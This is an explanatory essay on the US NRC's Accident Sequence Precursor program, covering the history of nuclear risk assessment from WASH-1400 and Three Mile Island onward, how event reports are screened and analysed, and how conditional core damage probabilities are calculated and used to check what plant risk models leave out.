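# Accident sequence precursor programs: using operating events to check what risk models leave out

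## Nuclear risk models and the origin of precursor analysis

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, runs the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program. Since 1979, the program's analysts have taken events in which something went wrong at a working reactor, nearly all of which ended harmlessly, and calculated the probability that each would have led to reactor core damage. They call an event a precursor if this probability is above a set level.

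Precursor analysts do their calculations with a model of how a plant can reach an accident, so every event they put through the model also serves as a check on it. Occasionally a plant fails in a way the model does not include. Coverage is the extent to which a risk model includes the ways the real system can fail, and precursors are one of the few sources of evidence about coverage from outside the model. Incomplete coverage is a problem for any risk model that starts from a list of foreseen failures, including the models people now draw up for artificial intelligence.

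### Building a probabilistic risk assessment

A reactor core keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so it needs cooling water long after shutdown. If the water level stays below the top of the fuel for long enough, the fuel overheats and breaks up. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists the ways this can happen at a plant and estimates how likely each one is.

The list begins with initiating events, which are disturbances that can start an accident, such as a loss of power from the grid, a broken pipe, or a failure of the main feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators that carry heat away from the reactor. For each one, the analyst draws an event tree that runs forward in time and branches wherever a safety system or an operator can succeed or fail. Each path from the initiating event to an end state is an accident sequence.

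In one example, a plant loses main feedwater, and the resulting rise in pressure opens a relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit. The example assumes that the reactor shuts down properly and that backup feedwater arrives, although a full tree has branches for both. Three questions remain.

| Sequence | Does the relief valve close again? | If not, do operators shut the block valve in the same line in time? | If not, does emergency injection replace the lost water? | End state |
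|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | – | – | Core safe |
| 2 | No | Yes | – | Core safe |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | Core safe |
| 4 | No | No | No | Core damage |

A single branch such as "no injection" can have many causes, which analysts trace with a fault tree, working backward from the failure through "and" and "or" gates. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, give the example of two open valves side by side. The flow stops only if both close, so an "and" gate joins the two failures. The failure of emergency injection would sit above an "or" gate, since injection fails if the pumps do not start, a valve stays shut, or somebody switches it off. The analyst enters failure rates for pumps, valves and people at the bottom of the tree and calculates the probability of the branch at the top.

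If the initiating event happens f times a year, the frequency of sequence 4 is f × p₁ × p₂ × p₃, where p₁ is the chance that the valve sticks, p₂ the chance that nobody isolates it given that it has stuck, and p₃ the chance that injection fails given both. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of every sequence in every tree that ends in core damage. It is the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. The probabilities must be conditional because one mistaken belief can cause two of the failures, in which case treating them as independent makes the product far too small.

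### Why no list is provably complete

The combined trees for a real plant contain perhaps billions of paths, and a PRA includes only some of them. Analysts drop some paths as too unlikely, and they can make a rough estimate of whether the dropped paths matter together. They can't do this for sequences that nobody thought of. Other sequences are hard to represent in the trees, because a valve may leak instead of being open or shut, and a fire may be small or large, caught early or late. Lewis and colleagues called completeness "in a mathematical sense" conceptually impossible. They asked only for reasonable assurance that the missing sequences add little to the risk, and they counted anything that changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more as significant.

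Reviewing the model on paper gives only part of that assurance. A reviewer can catch bad arithmetic, poor data and faulty logic, and may well think of a sequence that the modelers missed. But reviewers mostly know what the modelers know, whereas an event at a working plant depends on how people built, maintained and ran it, including any part they forgot to install. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, a history of the ASP program, Sattison (2004) concludes that the risk models may be inadequate if analysts cannot map noteworthy events onto them. However, a run of events that all fit the models does not prove that the next one will.

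### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The first PRA of commercial reactors was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400. An official 1957 study had estimated how bad a large reactor accident could be, and WASH-1400 also tried to estimate how likely one was. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, of the NRC's predecessor agency, directed the work. It took three years and cost $3 million, according to *Reactor Safety Study*, a short history on the NRC's website. Stephen Hanauer, an official who had come to support the idea, still had doubts. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes him as asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

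Critics attacked the very low accident probabilities in the study's executive summary. Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC about the issue, and the agency set up a review group in July 1977 (NRC, 1979). Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led the group, which is generally known as the Lewis Committee.

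In September 1978 the review group reported that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. The group could not tell whether the core-melt probability in WASH-1400 was too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bands were too narrow. Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty that added. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of WASH-1400's executive summary.

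The committee described itself as "of mixed minds" on completeness. Some members noted that American plants had by then run for several hundred reactor-years. They argued that if WASH-1400 had missed sequences that made the true risk at least ten times higher, early stages of those sequences should have begun to appear. They knew of none, with the possible exception of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and concluded that the missing sequences probably raised the risk by a small multiple at most. Another member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could reach that much confidence by applying the method to something as complex as a reactor.

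The argument from experience is good only if someone would recognize such an event on seeing it. The committee partly acknowledged this when it wrote that any such precursors had "so far escaped recognition". It recommended that significant sequences and precursors, as they appeared, "be subjected to the kind of analysis contained in WASH-1400", with peer review of the results. A precursor of the next major accident had occurred a year before the committee made this recommendation.

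### Davis-Besse, 1977, and Three Mile Island, 1979

On the evening of 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor near Toledo, Ohio (also the site of a well-known precursor in 2002), was running at 9 percent power. The reactor was new and had logged the equivalent of about one day at full power. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), a panel of experts that advises the NRC, included the NRC staff's reconstruction of what followed in the papers it sent to Udall.

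A spurious signal closed a feedwater valve. Pressure in the cooling circuit rose and the relief valve opened. Somebody had left a relay out of the relief valve's control circuit, so the valve opened and shut about nine times and then stuck open. The cooling circuit was now losing water, but the operators judged the amount of water by the level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the circuit under pressure, and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit drove that level up. Emergency injection started automatically, and the operators turned it off after about three minutes. Some twenty minutes into the event, they realized that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve. About 11,000 gallons of water had escaped as steam, and the main damage was to some insulation.

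Like Davis-Besse, Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania had a reactor designed by Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). On 28 March 1979 it lost its main feedwater at 97 percent power. The relief valve opened within seconds and stuck. Misled by the pressurizer level, the operators stopped one injection pump and throttled another to a minimum. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse in 1977, describes the two events as starting almost identically. But at Three Mile Island the block valve stayed open for 138 minutes. The core, which had been in commercial use for three months, gave off far more heat after shutdown than the fresh core at Davis-Besse, and much of it melted. In the small tree above, Davis-Besse followed sequence 2 and Three Mile Island followed sequence 4.

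Within two weeks of the first event, the plant's owner filed a licensee event report (LER), which a US plant operator must send the NRC after specified kinds of event. Joseph Kelly, an engineer at B&W, proposed telling customers when they could safely stop injection. A colleague replied that the Davis-Besse crew had acted as they were trained to. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who worked on emergency cooling, wrote to the company's licensing manager that operators should be free to stop injection only when the low-pressure pumps had been delivering ample water for ten minutes or when pressure and temperature were back to normal. He called it "a very serious matter". The question then moved to another part of the company, where some worried that longer injection would overfill the circuit, and no new instruction reached the operators of other B&W plants before the accident. By July 1979 newspapers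 were reporting that B&W's analyses, if sent out in time, might have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its severity. The NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* addressed this claim.

The harmless ending surely contributed to this. Only someone who asked what the same failures would have done at full power, with a well-used core and a slower crew, would have seen how serious the event was. Dunn did ask, but he was only one engineer writing memos.

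### What the 1975 model lacked

Udall asked what probability WASH-1400 would have assigned to these events before they happened. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that the question has no single answer, because the probability of a past event depends on how broadly one defines the class of events it belongs to. Attempts to answer the question are still informative.

WASH-1400 estimated the individual failures fairly well. Frank Rowsome, of the NRC's risk analysis staff, pointed out that its figures implied about 100 losses of feedwater at B&W plants up to March 1979, and there had been about 150. It put the chance of a relief valve failing to close at 1 in 100, and the staff's count after the accident came to 2 in 100. But it missed the link between losses of feedwater and the relief valve at B&W plants, where almost every loss of feedwater opened the valve. The pressurized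 water reactor that Rasmussen's team had studied was a Westinghouse plant, where this rarely happens. When three fellows of the advisory committee traced the Davis-Besse event on the WASH-1400 tree for such disturbances, they arrived at a sequence that does not end in core melt. The ASP program's sheet on the event, the NRC's *Precursor Description and Data*, adds that WASH-1400 had not considered the type of control system that set off the event.

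The fellows then drew a tree for B&W plants and worked out a frequency for the Three Mile Island sequence:

3 × 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.027 × 0.125 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

The calculation uses three losses of feedwater a year, a 50 percent chance that the plant had not blocked off its relief valve, a 3 percent chance of the valve sticking, and separate figures for operators cutting back injection and leaving the block valve open. They said all of this was possible before 1979, and that people would have anticipated such events if they had used the method properly.

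That seems too generous. B&W plants had run for about 30 reactor-years in total, so by the fellows' own figure, the chance of the accident happening by then was less than 1 in 200. Their treatment of operator error is the weak point. They got 0.027 by cubing 0.3, as if three people in the control room would each have to make the mistake independently. But those people were looking at the same gauge and following the same procedure, which the fellows themselves suspected was at fault. Engineers at Électricité de France, the French state utility, estimated the accident's probability at about 3 × 10⁻⁷ when they treated the failures as WASH-1400 did, and at as much as 6 × 10⁻³, or 20,000 times higher, when they included operator errors that linked the failures. So a tree for the right plant would have improved coverage by listing the sequence, but could still have ranked it much too low.

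### The founding of the program

The NRC ordered the Accident Sequence Precursor study on 7 June 1979, ten weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, and work began eight days later at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The program's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), traces the study to the Lewis Committee's recommendation. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives a second source, the agency's special inquiry into the accident, which concluded that systematic evaluation of operating experience "must be undertaken on an industrywide basis".

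The first task was to review past events. Minarick and Kukielka screened about 19,400 event reports for 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors, including Davis-Besse. They used these precursors to estimate how often core damage happens. Their models were crude. Sattison describes one set of standard event trees for each of the two American reactor types, covering four initiating events: loss of main feedwater, loss of offsite power, a small leak of coolant and a break in a steam line. The analysts drew new trees for events that did not fit the standard ones.

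Sattison thinks the timing was unfortunate. After the Three Mile Island accident, people wanted to know whether the files contained similar events, and how close other events had come to core damage. The program grew up around those questions and neglected broader aims, such as categorizing precursors and ranking them by frequency.

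## How reactor events are reported and screened

The first ASP analysts went back through a decade of old files. Analysts now review reports as they arrive, and most reports are screened out before anyone analyzes them with a risk model. American plants filed 165 licensee event reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Analysts identified nine precursors from those reports and a tenth from an inspection. How the other reports were screened out matters because an event can test a risk model only if someone compares the two.

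### What a plant must report

Section 50.73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.73) sets out the duty to report. Under the July 2026 text in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the licensee (the company that holds the plant's license) has 60 days after discovering an event to report it. Past events must also be reported if they occurred within three years of the discovery.

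Some reporting triggers are matters of fact. The licensee must report if the reactor trips (shuts down suddenly), or if emergency cooling, backup feedwater or the emergency diesel generators start outside a planned test. It must also report if the plant ran in a state that its technical specifications prohibit. The specifications set out which equipment has to work and how long it can be out of service. Other triggers take judgment. One is any event that could have stopped a system from doing a vital job, such as removing heat from the core. Another is an "unanalyzed condition that significantly degraded plant safety", which is useful for a coverage check because it can apply to conditions nobody foresaw.

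The report must make sense to a reader who knows reactors but doesn't know the particular plant. It covers the plant's state beforehand, the sequence of events with times, the cause and mechanism of each failure, if known, and the response of the crew and the safety systems. The licensee must also say what other equipment could have done the failed equipment's job. Precursor analysts need this information to work out what else would have had to fail for an accident to occur.

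The rule has a large gap. Safety systems usually have two or more trains, which are parallel sets of equipment that can each do the job. If one component fails while a redundant one is available, the licensee doesn't have to report it as a threat to the safety function. Other triggers may still apply, such as when the failure outlasts the limit in the technical specifications, but the NRC acknowledges that licensees don't typically file reports on single-train failures. The tenth precursor of 2024 was the failure of a diesel generator during a 24-hour test in October at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The generator was unavailable for 94 days, according to NRC records, and the failure had an inspection report but no licensee event report.

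### The first screening

Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, reads the reports first, except those related to security. It does this as part of a wider review that also supplies data on initiating events and system failures. A report goes forward if it meets at least one of the screening criteria, which the NRC drew up in 1988 and has since changed.

| Criterion | What meets it |
|---|---|
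| Complicated trip | An unplanned trip with a further problem, such as two or more control rods failing to insert, or a backup feedwater train being out for maintenance |
| Core damage initiator | A trip involving one of eight listed faults, including loss of offsite power, loss of coolant and a ruptured steam generator tube |
| Safety system failure | Loss of function in at least one train of a listed system, such as emergency cooling, backup feedwater or emergency power |
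| Licensee's own estimate | A calculation with the plant's PRA that puts the event at or above one in a million |
| Reviewer's experience | Any event that, in the reviewer's experience, could have led to core damage |

This first reading removes about 85 percent of reports. In 2024 it removed 141 of the 165 and left 24 potential precursors.

### The analyst's review

An ASP analyst at the NRC reviews the remaining reports. Often a rough calculation is enough to rule out an event. The analyst makes pessimistic assumptions about how long the equipment was out of service and how completely it failed, runs them through the NRC's model of that plant, and drops the event if the result is still below the precursor threshold.

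The analyst can also drop a report without a calculation. At Dresden 2 in Illinois, staff found air in the discharge piping of the high-pressure injection system. A contractor concluded that the system would have worked anyway, so there was no lost safety function to analyze. The analyst can do the same if equipment was out of service for less time than the technical specifications allow, or if a calculation "is not readily feasible" and other considerations point to a minimal effect on risk.

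Several things went wrong in some of the rejected events. In March 2024 a transformer at Waterford caught fire and badly damaged a second one, which cut off one of the plant's safety-related electrical buses from the grid. The reactor tripped, and the feedwater valves all went to manual control and let in too much water until the operators intervened. The analyst calculated a core damage probability of 6 in a million. The threshold for trips varies from plant to plant, and Waterford's is 18 in a million, so the event was not a precursor. A loss of offsite power at South Texas 1 that July was a precursor, although its probability was lower, at 4 in a million.

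Analysts rejected 16 of the 24 reports in 2024. The other eight yielded nine precursors, because one report from Susquehanna in Pennsylvania covered a diesel generator failure that affected both of the site's reactors. An unreported diesel generator problem at Waterford was the tenth precursor. Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators or their ventilation. Three precursors were at South Texas, which had previously had only one in the program's history.

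The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. There seem to have been no precursors in 2025 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for fiscal year 2025 has to include any such precursor, and it lists no events at commercial nuclear plants.

### Borrowing results from inspections

Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from another NRC program, the Significance Determination Process (SDP). When inspectors find that a licensee has done something wrong, which the NRC calls a performance deficiency, the SDP grades the consequences by color. Green means a risk below the precursor threshold, and White, Yellow and Red mean progressively higher risks above it. The SDP uses the same plant models as the ASP program and mostly the same assumptions, so since 2006 ASP analysts have been able to adopt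 the SDP's result instead of repeating the work. When they do, the official ASP result is a color rather than a number.

Staff can't use a result from the Significance Determination Process (SDP) in three situations. If the reactor tripped, the SDP usually has no suitable figure, because it does not normally calculate the chance of core damage given a trip. If the licensee did nothing wrong, there is no deficiency to grade. And if other equipment was out at the same time for an unrelated reason, the SDP will usually have left it out, since it assesses one deficiency at a time. In these cases staff carry out an independent analysis, according to the NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. The rule on trips seems to be flexible, as the 2024 list gives a White finding as the result for a trip at South Texas 2.

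The program needs its own analyses because an equipment failure can raise risk even when there was no performance deficiency. When a diesel generator failed at Sequoyah in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC's preliminary finding was worse than Green. After reviewing the licensee's evaluation, the agency decided that there had been no performance deficiency, only a minor violation that it could not directly tie to the failure, so there was no final SDP result. ASP analysts calculated the risk as 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other, and the failure counted as two precursors. The share of precursors that came from inspection findings was 69 percent in the ten years to 2016 and 51 percent in the ten years to 2024.

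Accepting the inspectors' grade saves the ASP program effort, but it can mean that nobody compares the event with a risk model. Inspectors can grade a deficiency Green by answering a set of screening questions, without a detailed risk evaluation. In May 2024, an operator at Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee closed the wrong valve and disabled one train of the system that removes heat after shutdown. The other train was out for planned maintenance, so the plant had neither for four minutes. Inspectors used the screening questions to grade the error Green, and the ASP program accepted the grade.

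Both of the program's sources may soon change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules. Its aims include new requirements for reporting nonemergency events and less routine reporting, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). An earlier NRC proposal on nonemergency events covered immediate notifications, which are required separately from the 60-day report. NRC staff have also proposed changes to the Reactor Oversight Process, the inspection program that produces the colored findings (ANS, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*). If licensees file fewer event reports, the ASP program will depend more on inspectors to catch failures like the one at Waterford.

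### Failures that overlap

Two failures that look minor separately can be serious if they overlap in time. The NRC calls this a windowed event. Suppose a diesel generator fails its monthly test and turns out to have been unable to run since it passed the previous one. During that month, the plant also had its other diesel out for five days of maintenance. For those five days, the plant was unknowingly without a working diesel generator to supply power if the grid failed.

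An overlap can also involve a trip. In another of the NRC's examples, a reactor trips and everything works as designed. Twenty days later, a backup cooling pump that the crew had not needed during the trip fails a test, and investigators conclude that it would have failed then too. The trip was more dangerous than it looked, but a reviewer can see this only by considering the two events together.

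Analysts look for overlaps mainly by searching the plant's other event reports. They search back at most a year from the event, and usually only over the period when the equipment was out of action. They also finish analyses faster than they used to, sometimes before the licensee has reported an overlapping failure, and they do not redo a finished analysis. The later report prompts its own search only if it passes the first screening.

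The missing reports on single trains are probably the bigger problem, because analysts searching the files cannot find a failure that nobody reported. They make up for some of this by reading inspection reports and talking to the risk analysts in the NRC's regional offices.

These gaps affect the scores of individual events, and they also weaken a good test of what a risk model covers. The model implies how often two trains should be out of action at the same time. If this happens much more often, the trains may share a cause that the model leaves out or underrates. But many single-train failures are missing from the files, so overlapping outages will look rarer than they are.

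### What the filter lets through

Most of the screening criteria list things that people already considered important. The eight initiators come from an NRC study of events between 1987 and 1995. The listed systems are the standard ones for shutting down and cooling a reactor. The criterion based on the licensee's own estimate is close to circular, because a kind of failure that a PRA leaves out will tend to get a low score.

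The screening lists mostly describe what failed rather than why, so a familiar failure with a new cause should still go forward for analysis. A reactor trip with a loss of offsite power goes forward whether a hurricane or a switchyard mistake caused it. The lists are weaker on equipment they omit. At Davis-Besse in 2002, the conditions behind the precursor included a degraded reactor vessel head, which is not on any of the current lists. A similar report today would go forward only if listed equipment was also faulty, as it was at Davis-Besse, or if the reviewer recognized the danger.

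The lists and time limits are also poor at catching connections between systems when those connections happened to do little harm. In December 2023, an electronic card in the controls of a backup cooling system failed at Hatch 2 in Georgia. Electrical noise from the card closed a steam valve and disabled the high-pressure injection system, which can also supply water to the reactor at high pressure. The licensee restored injection within about four hours, well under the 14-day limit, and the ASP analyst screened out the event without a calculation.

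That was a reasonable judgment about risk, but the four hours hardly matter when checking what the model leaves out. A fault in one system had disabled another that can stand in for it, although the first system stayed operable. If the plant's model treats the two systems as independent, it will understate the chance of losing both in any accident. The analyst didn't have to check whether the model treats them that way. The rule that lets analysts drop events that are hard to calculate creates a similar problem, because a failure that the model can't represent is bound to be hard to calculate.

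Screening therefore depends mainly on the reviewer's experience to catch something truly new. The laboratory now gets only 100 to 200 reports a year, so its reviewers can read each one properly, but they may well share the modelers' blind spots. The NRC records which criterion each potential precursor met, so it could count how many were flagged on the reviewer's judgment alone. The rejected reports from Dresden, Waterford, Watts Bar and Hatch were all flagged under criteria for a listed system or a complicated trip.

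The 2024 annual report concludes from the past decade's data that "no new component failure modes or mechanisms have been identified". This is some evidence that the models are fairly complete, but reviewers had already rejected most of the event reports, largely by checking them against lists of known problems. The NRC could find out how much this screening matters by randomly sampling the rejected reports each year, including those on short outages, and trying to map them onto the models.

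## How an event is mapped onto the model and given a probability

For each event that remains after screening, precursor analysts ask much the same question that Bert Dunn asked about Davis-Besse: given what went wrong, how likely was it that enough else would go wrong to damage the core? They answer it with a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model, the NRC's own PRA of the plant. The result is a single probability, but it depends on several choices that competent analysts could make differently.

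### Comparing the event with the model

The analyst first reconstructs the event. For a loss of offsite power, this includes which equipment was out for maintenance, when the grid became stable again, and when the control room operators learned that it was stable. The analyst then looks for each part of the event in the SPAR model. The initiating event should have an event tree, and each failure should match a basic event, an entry at the bottom of a fault tree, such as "pump A fails to start". The match has to be close. For example, the current edition of the NRC's handbook for this work, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), has one basic event for a diesel generator failing in its first hour of running and another for it failing in the next 23.

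Events fit the models more easily than they did when all reactors of a given type shared the same event trees. According to Sattison, analysts began sorting plants into classes in 1984, and for the events of 1994 they used 75 plant-specific models to cover more than 100 reactors.

If the model cannot represent part of an event, the analyst changes the model. Some changes are small. Most SPAR models have no event tree for a partial loss of offsite power, so the analyst uses the tree for a suitable kind of trip and marks the affected equipment as having no offsite power. If the model leaves out a support system, such as compressed air, the analyst marks everything that depends on it as failed. Other events require new branches or new fault trees, and a few have needed far more work.

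An earlier volume of the handbook, the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events Handbook* (2010), has checklists for such changes. One item is whether the model accounts for interactions between systems, such as fire sprinklers soaking electrical equipment. In a similar event at Hatch 1 in 1985, water from a fire-suppression system in the ventilation fell onto a control-room panel and a relief valve failed open.

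This comparison is the program's most direct check on coverage, but what the analyst learns may not reach the models of other plants. The NRC wants precursor analyses to lead to improvements in the SPAR models. However, the 2010 checklists also advise analysts to look up one-time changes from earlier analyses and ask whoever made them about problems, which suggests that some fixes were used only for the event that prompted them.

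Many models leave out some hazards entirely. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all the SPAR models in 2017 and added high winds in 2020, but in 2024 most still did not include internal fires or floods. If a failed pump would have mattered most during a fire, the analyst reads the licensee's fire studies and judges whether including fire would raise the event above the precursor threshold.

### Setting failures and leaving successes alone

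The NRC calls its central rule the failure memory approach. The analyst marks as failed whatever failed during the event, and leaves whatever worked, or was never needed, at its usual probability of failure. For example, a diesel generator that started and ran without trouble keeps its usual probability of failure.

The analyst counts equipment as failed if it couldn't have done its job in the accidents modeled. A diesel generator that takes 20 seconds to pick up its load instead of the required 10 may break the rules, but it doesn't count as failed if 20 seconds would have been soon enough in those accidents. A pump with a slow oil leak does count as failed if the oil would have run out before the pump finished its job, which is usually modeled as lasting 24 hours. If equipment was damaged but might have worked, the analyst can raise its probability of failure instead.

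A failure also raises the estimated probability that similar components will fail. A common-cause failure is the failure of several similar components for a shared reason, such as a design fault or a bad maintenance procedure. In an NRC example with three diesel generators, any one of which is enough, the chance of losing all three in a way that involves a shared cause is normally about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. Once one diesel has failed, the chance of losing the other two through a shared cause is 3.9 × 10⁻³, or 37 times as high, because whatever broke the first may also be present in the others. If the first diesel is only out for planned maintenance, the chance is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The software makes this adjustment when the analyst marks a component as failed, but not when the analyst just enters a failure probability of 1.

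The analyst then makes a first estimate without crediting the crew's efforts to fix things, and looks for recovery actions that could lower it. These include restoring a function by another route, such as starting a system by hand when the automatic signal fails, and repairing the broken part. In general, an action counts only if the crew would have had enough time and people, clear signs of the problem, and a procedure they had trained on. A licensee that wants credit for an action missing from the model has to show that the equipment, procedure and training existed at the time of the event.

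The SAPHIRE program solves the model by finding the combinations of failures that lead to core damage and adding up their probabilities. The analyst checks the leading combinations for any that make no sense or are missing, corrects the model and solves it again. Finally, the analyst reruns the calculation with other values for the most doubtful assumptions. A second analyst and a manager review the work. Since 2024, the NRC has also given licensees 30 days to comment on every precursor analysis. Previously, it sent them only those with a result of 1 in 10,000 or more.

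### CCDP and ΔCDP

If an initiating event occurred, such as a reactor trip, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

CCDP = P(core damage | the observed initiating event and failures)

Analysts set the probability of the observed initiating event to 1 in the model, regardless of how often such events happen, because this one has occurred. They set the probabilities of all other initiating events to 0.

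If equipment was failed or degraded but no initiating event occurred, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP):

ΔCDP ≈ (CDF with the equipment failed − usual CDF) × exposure time

The core damage frequencies are per year, and the exposure time is the fraction of a year during which the equipment was failed or degraded. Every initiating event keeps its usual frequency here, since any of them could have happened during that time.

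Exposure time is often uncertain because standby equipment can break without anyone noticing. If the equipment probably broke when it was last used, the analyst counts the whole period since then. If it deteriorated and could have failed at any point, the analyst counts half that period. In both cases the analyst adds the repair time. For equipment that wears out only while running, the analyst counts back to when it could no longer have run for 24 hours. In one of the NRC's examples, a component runs for four hours in each monthly test until it breaks down. Its last 24 hours of running were spread over six months, so the exposure time is six months, even though it passed five tests in that time.

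The NRC usually caps exposure time at one year, so a design error present since construction gets the same ΔCDP as one that lasted a year. Analysts can note the true duration in words, but the ΔCDP still understates the total risk from old, hidden errors, which are good candidates for what a risk model leaves out.

Planned maintenance needs care because the models already include it. They usually assume that a diesel generator is out for maintenance 1.48 percent of the time, or about 32 hours in three months. If one diesel was unable to run for three months and the other was out for maintenance for 15 hours of that time, the analyst makes no adjustment because the model already allows for more than this. If the two outages instead overlapped for 7 days out of 15, the analyst calculates ΔCDP separately for the 8 days with one diesel unavailable and the 7 days with both unavailable, then adds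 the results.

When a reactor trips while equipment is already failed, the analyst calculates both measures and reports the higher one. Adding them would count the same failure twice.

### The thresholds

An event is generally a precursor if its CCDP or ΔCDP is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). The NRC calls it an important precursor at one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) and a significant precursor at one in a thousand (10⁻³).

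The lowest threshold for degraded equipment is the same at every plant, but the threshold for initiating events can be higher. The NRC calculates two CCDPs for the plant where the event occurred, one for a permanent loss of main feedwater and one for a permanent loss of the condenser that normally takes away its steam. If the larger of the two is above 10⁻⁶, it becomes the threshold. Since 1988 this rule has kept routine trips, in which all the safety equipment was available, from counting as precursors.

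This rule also excluded the March 2024 transformer fire at Waterford, which the NRC's analyst modeled as a reactor trip with a partial loss of offsite power. Its CCDP of 6 × 10⁻⁶ was below the plant's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The diesel generator failure there that October did not involve a trip, so its threshold was only 10⁻⁶.

Oddly, this makes the threshold highest at the plants where losing feedwater or the condenser is most dangerous. These disturbances are fairly common, and a trip at those plants has to be more severe to count as a precursor. This lets analysts concentrate on unusual events, but it makes precursor counts a poor way to compare plants. The thresholds also don't take novelty into account. An event can follow a path that no model contains and still have a low CCDP because plenty of working equipment stood between it and core damage.

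### A worked example

A plant has two diesel generators, A and B, and either can power the safety equipment. B is out for maintenance when the plant loses offsite power and the reactor trips. Generator A starts, offsite power returns some hours later, and nothing is damaged.

If diesel A had failed, the plant would have had no AC power. It would still have had a steam-driven backup feedwater pump, which can cool the reactor while batteries power the pump's controls. If the pump worked, the crew would have had until the batteries ran down to restore AC power from the grid or a diesel. If the pump failed too, they would have had about an hour. The probabilities below are round numbers for illustration, not values from a real plant's model.

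| Sequence | Diesel A | Steam-driven pump | AC power back in time? | End state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs (0.97) | – | – | Core safe | 0.97 |
| 2 | Fails (0.03) | Works (0.95) | Yes (0.9) | Core safe | 0.02565 |
| 3 | Fails (0.03) | Works (0.95) | No (0.1) | Core damage | 0.00285 |
| 4 | Fails (0.03) | Fails (0.05) | Yes (0.5) | Core safe | 0.00075 |
| 5 | Fails (0.03) | Fails (0.05) | No (0.5) | Core damage | 0.00075 |

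The loss of offsite power and the absence of diesel B both have a probability of 1, so they don't appear in the table. The CCDP is the sum of sequences 3 and 5:

CCDP = 0.03 × (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.03 × 0.12 = 3.6 × 10⁻³

This would be a significant precursor. Without credit for restoring AC power, every failure of diesel A would lead to core damage, and the result would be 3 × 10⁻².

Now suppose that the plant never lost offsite power, but a test showed that diesel B had been broken for 30 days. Three more illustrative inputs are needed. The plant loses offsite power 0.03 times a year. Diesel A's chance of failing is now 0.05 instead of 0.03, because it may share whatever was wrong with B. And when both diesels are in service, the chance of losing both is 0.0015. Counting only accidents that begin with a loss of offsite power:

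ΔCDP = 0.03 × (0.05 − 0.0015) × 0.12 × 30/365 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

This is about 250 times lower than the CCDP, mainly because the plant is unlikely to lose offsite power in any given month.

An event similar to the first version happened at Catawba 2 in South Carolina on 6 February 1996. Two short circuits to ground cut the plant off from the grid and tripped the reactor. According to the NRC's notice about the event, diesel 2A started and supplied its bus, while 2B was out for maintenance on its battery charger. Water circulated through the core without pumps, and backup feedwater carried the heat away. The ASP program put the CCDP at 2 × 10⁻³, a little over half the figure in the example. This rough agreement is weak evidence for the example's figure, since other reasonable round numbers would have given a result several times higher or lower. But the event shows that a plant can come within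 about one failure of a blackout, suffer no damage, and still get one of the highest scores in the program's recent history. By mid-2024 the NRC had identified only one later significant precursor, at Davis-Besse in 2002.

Scores from different decades are harder to compare. Point Beach 1 in Wisconsin lost offsite power in an ice storm in 1971, and both of its diesels started. The NRC lists that event at 2 × 10⁻³, the same as Catawba, which had only one diesel. The loss of offsite power at South Texas 1 in July 2024 scored 4 × 10⁻⁶, 500 times lower. Plants differ and have become safer, but the NRC acknowledges that the simplified calculations it used until 1992 may have overestimated the risk from some events.

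### Disagreements over recovery

Credit for recovery can change the result substantially. In the worked example, if the chance of having no AC power when the batteries run down is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the CCDP rises from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 6.5 × 10⁻³. The true probability depends on details such as who was on shift and which breakers still had power.

The SPAR models seem to give too much credit for some recovery actions. Most of them allow for the return of offsite power after the plant's batteries run out, but operators typically need battery power to work the breakers that reconnect the plant to the grid. The NRC now tells analysts to remove this credit unless the crew has another method and has trained on it. The models also allow for repairs to diesel generators late in a long blackout, but at most plants with minimum staffing, the people making those repairs would by then have left to set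 up portable emergency equipment.

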